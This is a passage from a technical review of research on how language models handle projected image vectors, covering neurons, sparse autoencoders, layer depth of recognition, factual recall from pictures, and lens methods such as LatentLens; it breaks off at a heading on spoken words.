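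Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, soon showed that the comparison with full training had depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for nearly every task, and it was too high for training all the weights. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates on four tasks and chose the best for each case. They also fixed the code for ListOps, a test of nested list operations. The code had been cutting off long sequences and dropping closing brackets.

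| The 12 transformer layers | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, kept fixed | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Trained on text, kept fixed | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, then trained on the task | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trained on text, then on the task | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Fixed layers are clearly worse than trained ones on three of the four tasks, so the claim that they match full training is wrong. Training on text helped the fixed layers every time, but random layers came within five points of text-trained ones on ordinary CIFAR-10. The transformer's design matters, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments a random transformer reached 61.7%, while a random LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, reached only 34.4%.

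Some of the benefit of text training may also have little to do with language. Lu and colleagues gave each random layer's weights the same average and spread as those in the matching GPT-2 layer. This nearly closed the gap with the pretrained layers on ListOps and handwritten digits, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Later experiments also found that text training gives layers a useful starting point for vision. *Better Together* (2025) built an image classifier on BERT's weights and found that it beat one with random starting weights, whether or not the layers stayed frozen. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) also reports gains from keeping language-trained layers frozen for vision, but only after a preparatory stage that trains part of the model on images with random labels. It says that reusing such weights directly for vision is not guaranteed to work.

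These experiments only partly support the architectural explanation. A random transformer can carry information about a photograph to a trained output layer, which learns to interpret it. In a captioning system, the output layer is fixed too, so the earlier layers must turn an image of an apple into the same internal signals that lead to the word "apple" when the input is text. A random transformer has no such signals. The architecture can explain why a strange vector passes through the layers without disrupting them, but the output is a sensible sentence because the model was trained on text and the projector learned to make use of that training.

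### Do image and language models learn the same structure?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their theoretical argument considers models that learn which observations tend to occur together. For such a model, the similarity between two observations a and b should approach

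log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, so both models would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the argument.

Huh and colleagues measured how well vision and language models agree using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means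 strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They also cite LiMBeR and LLaVA as evidence, although a matrix can successfully connect a vision model to a language model even if the two don't share an arrangement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim by shuffling the pairs to measure how high unrelated data would score. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, wider models scored higher by chance. Deeper models also had an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Once both effects were corrected for, the trend on these measures largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

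*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When the pool grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the pool, always covering the nearest 1%. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

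*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since the test becomes stricter when the pool grows and the number of neighbours stays fixed. That is true, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange things within them.

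Broad agreement could make a projector easier to learn, and might help it with categories that its training captions never mentioned, but it doesn't explain why the layers tolerate unfamiliar vectors. Huh and colleagues say that a model trained on one kind of data can't immediately process another. Their comparison uses vectors from inside the language model, after it has read a whole caption, and picks the layers that match best. A projector has to supply its vectors at the input, where the model has normally only looked up a vector for each word.

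## At what depth image content reaches the model's own features

When a frozen language model names the animal in a photograph, some of its layers must turn the projector's vectors into the signals that lead to the animal's name. Those layers were trained on text. This conversion might happen in the first layers or only after many layers of processing. The depth matters because a model that identifies an object only in its later layers may already have passed the layers that retrieve facts about that object.

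### Neurons that turn pictures into words

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied the version of LiMBeR that connects BEIT to GPT-J. The matrix connecting the two models makes one visual token per image patch, and it is the only part that was trained on images and text together.

They first checked whether the matrix translates patches into words. For 1,000 COCO photographs, they took the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each visual token and used CLIP to score how well these matched the picture. The nearest tokens scored 19.17 on average, compared with 19.22 for tokens near random vectors and 23.62 for GPT-J's captions. For one patch in a picture of a snowboarder, the nearest tokens were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged".

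These vectors must still contain the picture's content, because GPT-J's captions depend on it. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the neurons that respond to that content. A neuron here means one of the pattern detectors in a layer's feed-forward part, together with the vector it adds to the residual stream. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each.

To rank them, the researchers took the first noun of each caption, such as "horse", and computed an attribution score for every neuron at every image patch:

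attribution = z · ∂y/∂z

Here z is the neuron's value before the nonlinear function, and y is the logit for "horse". If z is 2 and the derivative of y with respect to z is 0.5, the score is 1, which estimates how much the logit would fall if z were 0. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all neurons.

The estimate assumes that the derivative stays constant as the neuron's value falls to zero, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic. It can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two horse neurons each have a value of 2, and the logit is their sum, capped at 2. A small change in either neuron then has no effect, so both score zero, yet silencing both would lower the logit from 2 to 0.

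To find out which tokens a high-scoring neuron promotes, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to its output vector, as the logit lens does with a whole internal vector. A neuron in layer 14 that responds to horses promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". One in layer 8 promotes "upstairs", "homeowners" and "apartments". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly word fragments or symbols, and the researchers left these neurons out of some analyses.

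Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. They responded to particular content rather than to pictures in general. Neurons chosen for one category of photographs were more active on new pictures of that category than on others. The image patches that most strongly activated these neurons also overlapped the object better than the patches that most strongly activated random neurons.

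Zeroing the 6,400 neurons with the highest attribution scores, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average. Zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The top neurons clearly matter for the caption, but random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them may hardly respond to a given picture. Zeroing neurons that are very active but have low attribution scores would be a stricter test.

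A neuron responds to only one direction, so it can detect a horse in a vector whose nearest tokens have nothing to do with horses. Similarly, the toy model's units were unaffected by the large fourth coordinate.

### Testing whole vectors with a text-trained autoencoder

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a visual token in CLIP-Gemma, taken as a whole, comes to resemble the vectors that text produces, which single neurons don't show. They used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Gemma's internal vectors for text. These autoencoders have labelled features for every layer.

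Because Gemma stayed frozen, its features remained where the autoencoders had learned to find them. A visual token that an autoencoder handles worse than text must therefore itself be unlike text. (The autoencoders learned from the base version of Gemma-2-2b, while CLIP-Gemma uses the version trained to follow instructions. Venhoff and colleagues ran text through the same model as a baseline, which should account for most of this difference.)

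They used three measures at each layer:

- **Reconstruction error** is the squared distance between a visual token and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- **Sparsity** is the share of the autoencoder's features that are active. Text activates only a few.
- **Label matching** tests whether the features fit the picture. GPT-4o looked at the labels of the three most active features, leaving out features that respond to a wide range of inputs, and judged whether any of them strongly matched something in the image.

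On all three measures, the visual tokens converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer.

The first measure may exaggerate the early mismatch, because squared error grows with a vector's length. If an autoencoder is off by a tenth of each vector's length, its squared error is 0.25 for the toy "apples" vector and 400 for a copy 40 times as long. Extra length can also push more features above the threshold for being active. Label matching is less affected by length, and it also rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers.

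Layer 18 is more than two-thirds of the way through Gemma, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their neurons in the first third or so of GPT-J. The models and encoders differ, but the results would be compatible even if they didn't, because a neuron can respond to one component of a vector that, as a whole, still looks unlike text. Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens resemble text vectors from later layers as soon as they enter the model, so they could differ from the vectors an early-layer autoencoder was trained on.

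Gradual convergence may also depend on where image information enters the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found this convergence in a model that receives visual tokens at the input, but not in models that receive image information separately at individual layers.

### Late convergence is not universal

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with three image encoders and three frozen language models. Visual tokens again became text-like only in late layers in both sizes of Gemma 2, but they never did in Llama-3.1-8B. There, their reconstruction error stayed high, they activated too many features at every layer, and the feature labels seldom matched the picture.

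Llama could still use the images. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, it scored 41.0 on GQA, compared with 43.5 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Both models had 76.6% accuracy on POPE. A frozen model can therefore answer questions about a picture even if its visual tokens never resemble text when measured with an autoencoder. However, the Llama and Gemma autoencoders come from different projects, which may explain some of the contrast between the models.

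Kravets and colleagues then trained the projector to produce text-like vectors. Their method, VISTA, adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_text + (1/5) Σ ‖SAE_l(v_l) − v_l‖²

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer, v_l is a visual token's vector at layer l, and SAE_l(v_l) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The sum covers the first five layers. The language model and autoencoders stay fixed, so training can lower the second term only by changing the projector.

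With this term, visual tokens resembled text from the first layer in both Gemma and Llama. This isn't surprising, because the loss optimizes for something close to it. The rise in label matching is more informative, because a vector could be easy to reconstruct from features unrelated to the picture. For DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma, the matching rate roughly tripled on average.

Making the vectors more text-like had mixed effects on benchmark scores. With DINOv2, Llama's GQA score rose from 41.0 to 51.6, while the smaller Gemma's fell from 43.5 to 42.1. With CLIP and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the score fell from 49.6 to 44.2.

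### Making a picture from a word's vector

Other work finds a connection between images and words much earlier in the model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports partial alignment in the input embedding space. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested the early layers by working backwards from words to images.

Researchers took a word such as "Jupiter" and recorded its vector at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the image's vectors at that layer pointed in a similar direction to the word's. GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, then guessed what the image showed. If the model represented the word "Jupiter" and pictures of Jupiter in unrelated ways, matching the vectors should not produce a picture of Jupiter.

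Optimising pixels freely can produce noise that fools one model but not another. To discourage this, the researchers built the image from layers at many resolutions, randomly shifting it and adding noise during the search. They also subtracted the average vector of 100 other words from the word's vector, and the average vector of a grey image from the picture's. This removes what all words or all pictures have in common. An autoencoder has to reconstruct that shared part too, which is one reason the two methods can give different depths.

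At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 70% of the seasons. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at almost every layer. These results depend on a hint, because each question named the category, as in "What season is in the image?" Guessing would get a quarter of the seasons right. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals.

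Some of the images contained the word itself in writing, though Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. Such an image would still show a link between pictures and words, but the link could be to the writing rather than to what the thing looks like.

A check with ordinary photographs avoids this problem. At most layers, the vector for "apple" was more similar to pictures of apples than to pictures of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 22, both words were more similar to white noise than to either fruit, and the synthesised images also became unrecognisable around these layers. Neither effect appeared in another model, InternVL 3 8B.

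A failed search doesn't prove that a layer lacks alignment, since the optimisation may have missed a suitable image. The recognition rates are therefore lower bounds. They are also weak evidence about frozen language models, because Gemma 3's image training updated the language model but not the image encoder, and so could have adapted the early layers to images.

### Changing visual answers with directions from text

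If visual tokens and text share features, adding a text feature to a visual token should change how the model describes the image. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PaliGemma 2, which started from the text-only Gemma 2 and was then trained on images.

They showed it a yellow-orange square and took the direction for "red" from an autoencoder trained on the text-only model. At layer 20, they added this direction to the vectors at the image's positions:

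h′ = h + α · v_red

As α grew, the model's most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange, then to red once α passed 75. A direction learned from text still worked on image vectors after training on images. The test doesn't show that the model mixes the colours as it would in a real picture, because the added direction might simply make the word "red" more likely.

Gan and colleagues also used such directions to improve answers. The most successful version, mean shift, takes sentences that contain words for a concept, such as "left" and "above" for spatial relations, and subtracts the average vector of the other words from the average vector of the concept words. They chose the layer and strength on separate training questions.

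For the 3-billion-weight PaliGemma 2, this raised accuracy on 150 spatial test questions from 76.0% to 83.3%, or 11 more correct answers. Changing only the text positions produced the full gain, while changing only the image positions produced four more correct answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the model processes the question.

The largest gain was on CLEVR, a test that asks models to count simple shapes. Another model, Idefics3, improved from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without steering, it had scored higher (66.5%) on a harder version of the test, so something other than difficulty was probably holding it back on CLEVR. Steering may have fixed that problem without improving the model's vision.

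Kravets and colleagues ran a similar but more local test on a frozen language model. They changed only the patches that covered a particular object, for example by subtracting the text feature for "cat" or adding the one for "dog". In one example, adding "dog" changed "a cat sitting on a couch" to "a dog sitting on a couch", while subtracting "cat" produced a person on the couch. An AI judge gave 2 points if the object changed and the description contained no invented details, 1 if the object changed but the description contained invented details, and 0 if the change failed. The table gives average scores over 100 pictures for the smaller Gemma.

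| Encoder | Remove, ordinary training | Remove, VISTA | Replace, ordinary training | Replace, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

VISTA had a large effect with DINOv2 but no effect, or a negative one, with CLIP. The likely reason is that CLIP spreads information about an object across the image. The patch where a feature such as "cat" was most active lay on the matching object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. Editing the cat's patches therefore leaves much of CLIP's information about the cat unchanged.

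The improvement with DINOv2 is good evidence that the frozen layers can respond to text features at image positions, but part of the improvement could come from vector length. VISTA's loss penalises squared error, which may encourage shorter visual tokens, and steering at a fixed strength would change shorter tokens more.

### Recognising a thing too late to recall facts about it

In the aeroplane example from Frozen, the model had to recognise an aeroplane and then recall who invented it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) call this a two-hop problem and argue that the order of the layers can make the second hop fail.

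Earlier research suggests that text-only models recall facts in two stages. When a model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", the feed-forward parts of its early layers add associated information, such as "Argentina", at the positions of the name. Later, attention moves the relevant fact to the position where the model writes its answer. If the model receives a photograph and recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the vector has already passed through the early layers, so they cannot use the glacier's identity to add that information.

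Text-only models have a similar difficulty with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" The model must first identify the inventor, and it may do so too late for the early layers to recall the mother. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation with back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer and feeds it into an earlier one in a second pass. The model then often answered correctly, which suggests that the early layers held the fact but had lacked the inventor's identity on the first pass.

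To measure the problem for images, Venhoff and colleagues built a set of 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. For each model, they kept only the questions where it could name the thing in the picture. They then compared the model's answer from the picture with the answer its original language model gave when it received the name as text. Each model answered 1,000 such questions. The last two columns show accuracy when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer.

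| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
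| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Of the 14 models tested, 11 did worse with pictures. The LLaVA models lost more than a third of their accuracy. The two Gemma 3 models and the larger Qwen2.5-VL model lost none. Gemma 3 trained on images from the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL started from a text-only model, but then trained on over 4 trillion tokens of images and text.

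Fine-tuning may also contribute to the gap for LLaVA. Its language model was fine-tuned on images, while the "name in text" column comes from the model before that fine-tuning, so LLaVA may have lost some of the missing facts in the process. Testing LLaVA on the same questions with the name in text would separate the two explanations.

Venhoff and colleagues tested their explanation on five models by adding noise to the name or picture to estimate how much each layer contributed to correct answers. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the positions of the name and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. When given a picture, the three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used the early layers.

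The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify the pictured object, out of 50 categories, from each layer's vectors at the question's positions. In LLaVA, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, it was high throughout. These results show by which layer information about the object has reached the question, but the image positions might contain it in earlier layers.

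### Attempts to recover the missing facts

In the most direct test, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original language model answered correctly and LLaVA got wrong. They recorded the early layers' feed-forward outputs for the name in text and inserted them into LLaVA as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% for inserting them at a random position and 13% for back-patching LLaVA's own vectors.

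The result supports the idea that the outputs of the early layers are part of what LLaVA lacks. The comparison with random positions is somewhat uneven, though, because the main method chose the position that seemed most likely to push LLaVA towards the original model's answer, which was correct for every question in the test. The weak result for back-patching also fits the theory poorly. If late recognition were the whole problem, sending the recognised object through the early layers again should have helped more.

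Reasoning in text is a simpler way around the problem. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name enters at the first layer like any other text, and the early layers can retrieve facts about it. As the table shows, this closed the gap for Pixtral-12B and nearly closed it for Pixtral-Large. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained nothing, but LLaVA-1.5-13B gained nine points, which suggests that the 13B model had not simply forgotten those facts.

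A newer model still answers questions less accurately from photographs than when given the name of the pictured thing, but the gap is small. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions. The model named the pictured thing in 35% and 47% of cases but answered correctly from the photograph in 6% and 11%. Most of the difference between naming and answering comes from the questions being hard, since accuracy was only 8% and 14% when the question included the name.

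Late recognition may also affect whether a model answers from a statement in its prompt or from memory. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower using either its name or a picture. They used only things that the model could recognise and had already learned the fact about. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned, rather than the stated one, 2% of the time with the name and 83% with a picture. When asked for the artist of a work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 4% of the time with the name and 52% with a picture. The gap varied widely and was absent for some questions, such as birth years in Gemma-3-12B.

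Paraselli and colleagues found that when the subject is named, early-layer attention to the false statement suppresses the feed-forward parts that would retrieve the remembered fact. When the subject is pictured, the model identifies it too late for this suppression to happen, so it answers from memory. Back-patching, which here meant copying the image's late-layer vectors into the first layer, brought the rate of answers from memory down close to the rate for names. Written reasoning did not reliably close the gap between pictures and names.

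These findings are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were the two models in which Venhoff and colleagues' classifiers could identify the pictured object from the earliest layers, yet Paraselli and colleagues attribute the same models' behaviour to slow recognition. The difficulty of the pictures may explain the difference. The classifiers chose among 50 ImageNet categories, while the later study used pictures of particular celebrities, buildings and artworks. A model may recognise a tower several layers before it identifies which tower it is.

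Neither study examined the layers of a model with a frozen language model. CLIP-Gemma's late convergence suggests that a frozen model could have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because training cannot adapt its early layers to images. Testing factual recall in CLIP-Gemma with and without VISTA's extra loss would show whether a better projector is enough to fix the problem.

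## Whether projected image vectors can be read as language

The words nearest to LiMBeR's vectors for a snowboarder included "heels" and "merits", which suggests that a projector's output can't be read as language. Krojer and colleagues argue that comparing visual tokens with fixed token embeddings is the wrong test. A visual token that is far from all of those embeddings might still resemble a contextual representation, the vector a word has after the model has processed it in a sentence.

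### Comparing image patches with words in captions

Their method, LatentLens, starts by building a collection of such vectors. The language model reads about three million short captions from Visual Genome, which describe parts of photographs. Krojer and colleagues store the vector at each word from eight of the model's layers, keeping up to 20 examples per vocabulary token. In the caption "stone tower with gold clocks", for example, attention has added information about the tower and the gold to the vector at "clocks" by the middle layers.

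The model then receives a photograph of a tower. The researchers take the visual token for one patch, at any layer, and compute its cosine similarity to every stored vector from all eight layers. The closest vectors, together with their captions, describe the patch. Here the nearest is the vector at "clocks".

Context helps separate a word's meanings. An image patch showing a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The embedding table has only one vector for "stories", which covers both floors and tales. LatentLens can also return whole words where the other methods return fragments, because it can look up the rest of the word in the caption.

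The logit lens also differs from LatentLens in giving words that might come next, such as "Obama" for "Barack". On an image patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

### How many visual tokens are readable

To measure readability, Krojer and colleagues showed GPT-5 the picture with a box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, along with the five best words without their captions. They counted a visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word fitted. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own majority verdict on 84.4% of the 1,020 examples they labelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68.

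LatentLens was tested on 15 systems. Nine of them paired one of three frozen language models with one of three image encoders, and only the projector between them, a three-layer network, was trained. The other six were existing models, such as LLaVA-1.5, and in most of these the language model had also been trained on images. Averaged over systems and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for nearest-token reading and 24% for the logit lens. The existing models varied widely, from 33% to 86%.

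The table shows four of the nine systems with frozen language models. The last column gives GPT-4o's rating of each system's captions, from 1 to 10.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
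| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

The standard for "interpretable" is generous. Most of the fitting words named something visible in the patch, but others named something elsewhere in the picture or were only loosely related. "Foreground" and "background", which suit almost any photograph, were among the most common loosely related words.

LatentLens also has an advantage because its stored words all come from descriptions of pictures, whereas a model's vocabulary is full of word fragments and pieces of code. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) show that the choice of candidate words can make a large difference. They applied the logit lens to 173,173 visual tokens in the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The top word named an object in the picture for only 2.03% of the tokens when they used the full vocabulary, but for 40.44% when they allowed only 176 object words.

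The restriction does some of the work, but it can't produce such a score by itself. If five of the 176 words fitted a picture, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The correct word had therefore been ranked fairly high among the object words all along, below many unrelated words. (The share of tokens with a correct word among the top 30 was 89.24%, which is less impressive, because a random ranking would achieve about 61% with five fitting words.)

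LatentLens can be checked in a similar way. With a projector trained for only 100 steps, Krojer and colleagues found about 12% of visual tokens interpretable, so the picture-related captions alone don't explain a score of around 70%. The captions could still explain part of LatentLens's lead over nearest-token reading, and limiting nearest-token reading to the words in the captions would show how much.

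Not every visual token needs to be readable, because some do little for the model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* applied nearest-token reading, which it calls EmbedLens, to LLaVA-1.5-7B and several other models. It sorted the visual tokens into three groups:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical in every picture. Some of them attract a lot of attention anyway.
- **Dead tokens**, about 30% of the total, are also repetitive but receive little attention.
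- **Alive tokens**, about 60%, carry information about the particular picture.

Removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sinks made no real difference. LatentLens found 55% to 62% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens interpretable, which is close to the share of alive tokens, but nobody has shown that the interpretable tokens are the alive ones.

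Even useful tokens are seldom close to the word for their object. Among tokens inside the box around a labelled object, only about 2% had the object's label among their five nearest words at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. This test is much stricter than the GPT-5 test, because the exact label for the object in that patch must appear. A single token can also combine several kinds of information. In a small test with objects that each fitted into one patch, the model recognised six objects and gave the right colour and number for five of them.

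### Input vectors that resemble middle-layer text

Because LatentLens searches several layers at once, it also shows which layer's text a visual token resembles most. Krojer and colleagues found that the closest text for a vector at the input usually came from the middle layers, not from layer 1 as one might expect, where words have mixed with their context only a little. With OLMo and SigLIP, most matches for input vectors came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the matches came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token was in. This jump to later layers, which the researchers call the Mid-Layer Leap, also appeared in all six existing models.

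The resemblance is only partial. For Llama 3 with CLIP, the highest similarities at layer 16 fell into two groups, one around 0.15 to 0.2 and the other around 0.35 to 0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the higher group may represent the main content of the picture and the lower group the background.

Visual tokens were also longer than text vectors in all nine systems, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The extra length was spread across all the coordinates rather than concentrated in a few. Visual tokens changed little as they passed through the model. By layer 4, a text vector's similarity to its starting point had often fallen below 0.4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in a small qualitative study of LLaVA-1.5, that the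 image regions active at the projector's output were still active at layer 6.

Krojer and colleagues say visual tokens change slowly because the encoder and projector have already done the work that early layers do for text. The length of the vectors is another likely cause, since adding a layer's output to a long vector barely changes its direction. Either way, if a visual token is nearly the same at the input and at layer 8, finding it readable at layer 8 adds little evidence beyond finding it readable at the input.

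*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* shrank LLaVA's visual token vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text tokens, and the model understood images less well. This suggests that the vectors' length keeps the early layers from altering the image content. However, LLaVA's language model was trained with long visual vectors, so it may have understood images less well simply because the short ones were unfamiliar.

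In another experiment, the visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered the model at layer 5. After retraining, the average score was 53.3, slightly above the original 52.7. Entering at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. The first few layers therefore appear to contribute little to processing visual tokens in this model. The result is weaker evidence that the original tokens already suited layer 5, because retraining could have adapted them to it.

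### Readability depends on the training task

Krojer and colleagues varied the training of one system, OLMo with CLIP, to find out what makes visual tokens readable. In the original system, 72.3% of visual tokens were interpretable. The last column of the table shows how many of a visual token's five nearest words stayed the same, on average.

| Change to the training | Change in interpretable tokens | Words in common with the original |
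|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 points | 2.5 |
| One matrix as the projector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Captions of one sentence | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Location question, language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Location question, language model trained | −30.2 | 0.0 |

A single matrix produced vectors as readable as those from the three-layer network, so the projector doesn't need to be complicated. Also training the language model made the tokens more readable. The researchers suggest that the model's weights may then act as an extension of the projector.

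Changing the task had by far the largest effect. Instead of writing captions, the system learned to answer questions such as "Where is the dog?" with "top" or "bottom". The proportion of interpretable tokens fell to about 38%, and none of the nearest words matched the original ones. Krojer and colleagues report that the fitting words were the same few general terms, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Words that say almost nothing about a particular picture can therefore count towards these scores, including the 68% average.

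Both tasks used the same encoder and language model, so connecting the two isn't enough to produce readable vectors. They appear when the loss rewards the projector for helping the model write descriptions. The location task still requires some information about objects, because the model has to find the dog before it can say where it is. If the system did better than guessing from where things usually appear in pictures, its visual tokens must have carried that information in a form LatentLens couldn't read. However, the only alternative task tested had single-word answers. Testing questions about colour or material would show whether readability requires full captions or just a wider range of answers.

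Readability also developed unevenly across layers during training. After 1,000 steps of caption training, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1, but only 17% were in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, the figure was about 75% in all layers. The length of the vectors may explain the early gap. Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens grew longer as their single-task connectors trained, so the layers may at first have altered short but readable vectors too much.

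### Does the model use what the lens finds?

Krojer and colleagues did not establish whether LatentLens's descriptions affect what a model writes. In early experiments they deleted either interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some of the models behaved strangely and they left out the results. One fitting word per patch is evidently not enough for a good caption, since all three systems with DINOv2 scored much worse on captions than the others although their visual tokens were about as readable. In the earlier table, Llama 3 with DINOv2 has the most readable tokens and the worst captions.

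A later method gives better evidence on use. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) first studied how models read text in images. They placed random words on photographs and looked for attention heads whose output favoured the right word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average value, the models could no longer transcribe the words.

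These heads turned out to do more than read writing. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". A head that attends fully to one position multiplies the vector there by two fixed matrices, W_V and W_O. Adding up these products for the selected heads gives a single matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

Feucht and colleagues read a visual token x from any layer by computing Lx and passing the result to the unembedding matrix. This gave sensible words from layer 0, where the ordinary logit lens produced mostly noise. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method did about as well as LatentLens on most models and scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

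They then ran the calculation backwards to find the direction v that makes these heads favour a given word. To turn a tractor into a revolver, they changed the visual tokens at every layer:

x ← x − λ v_tractor + αλ v_revolver

Here λ measures how strongly x contains the tractor direction, so patches without a tractor hardly change. With α set to 4, Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, combining the new object with the wheels and licence plate still in the picture. In another example, an ant became an iPod with the ant's glossy, reddish-brown surface.

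The edits, which a model judged on 256 pictures, worked better than edits that used the unembedding vectors directly. This is good evidence that Qwen3-VL uses the directions that the method reads. But the edits worked best when the added concept was several times stronger than the one it replaced. They also covered every layer at once, so they don't show where Qwen3-VL used the information. Qwen3-VL is also not a frozen text-only model.

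### Spoken words

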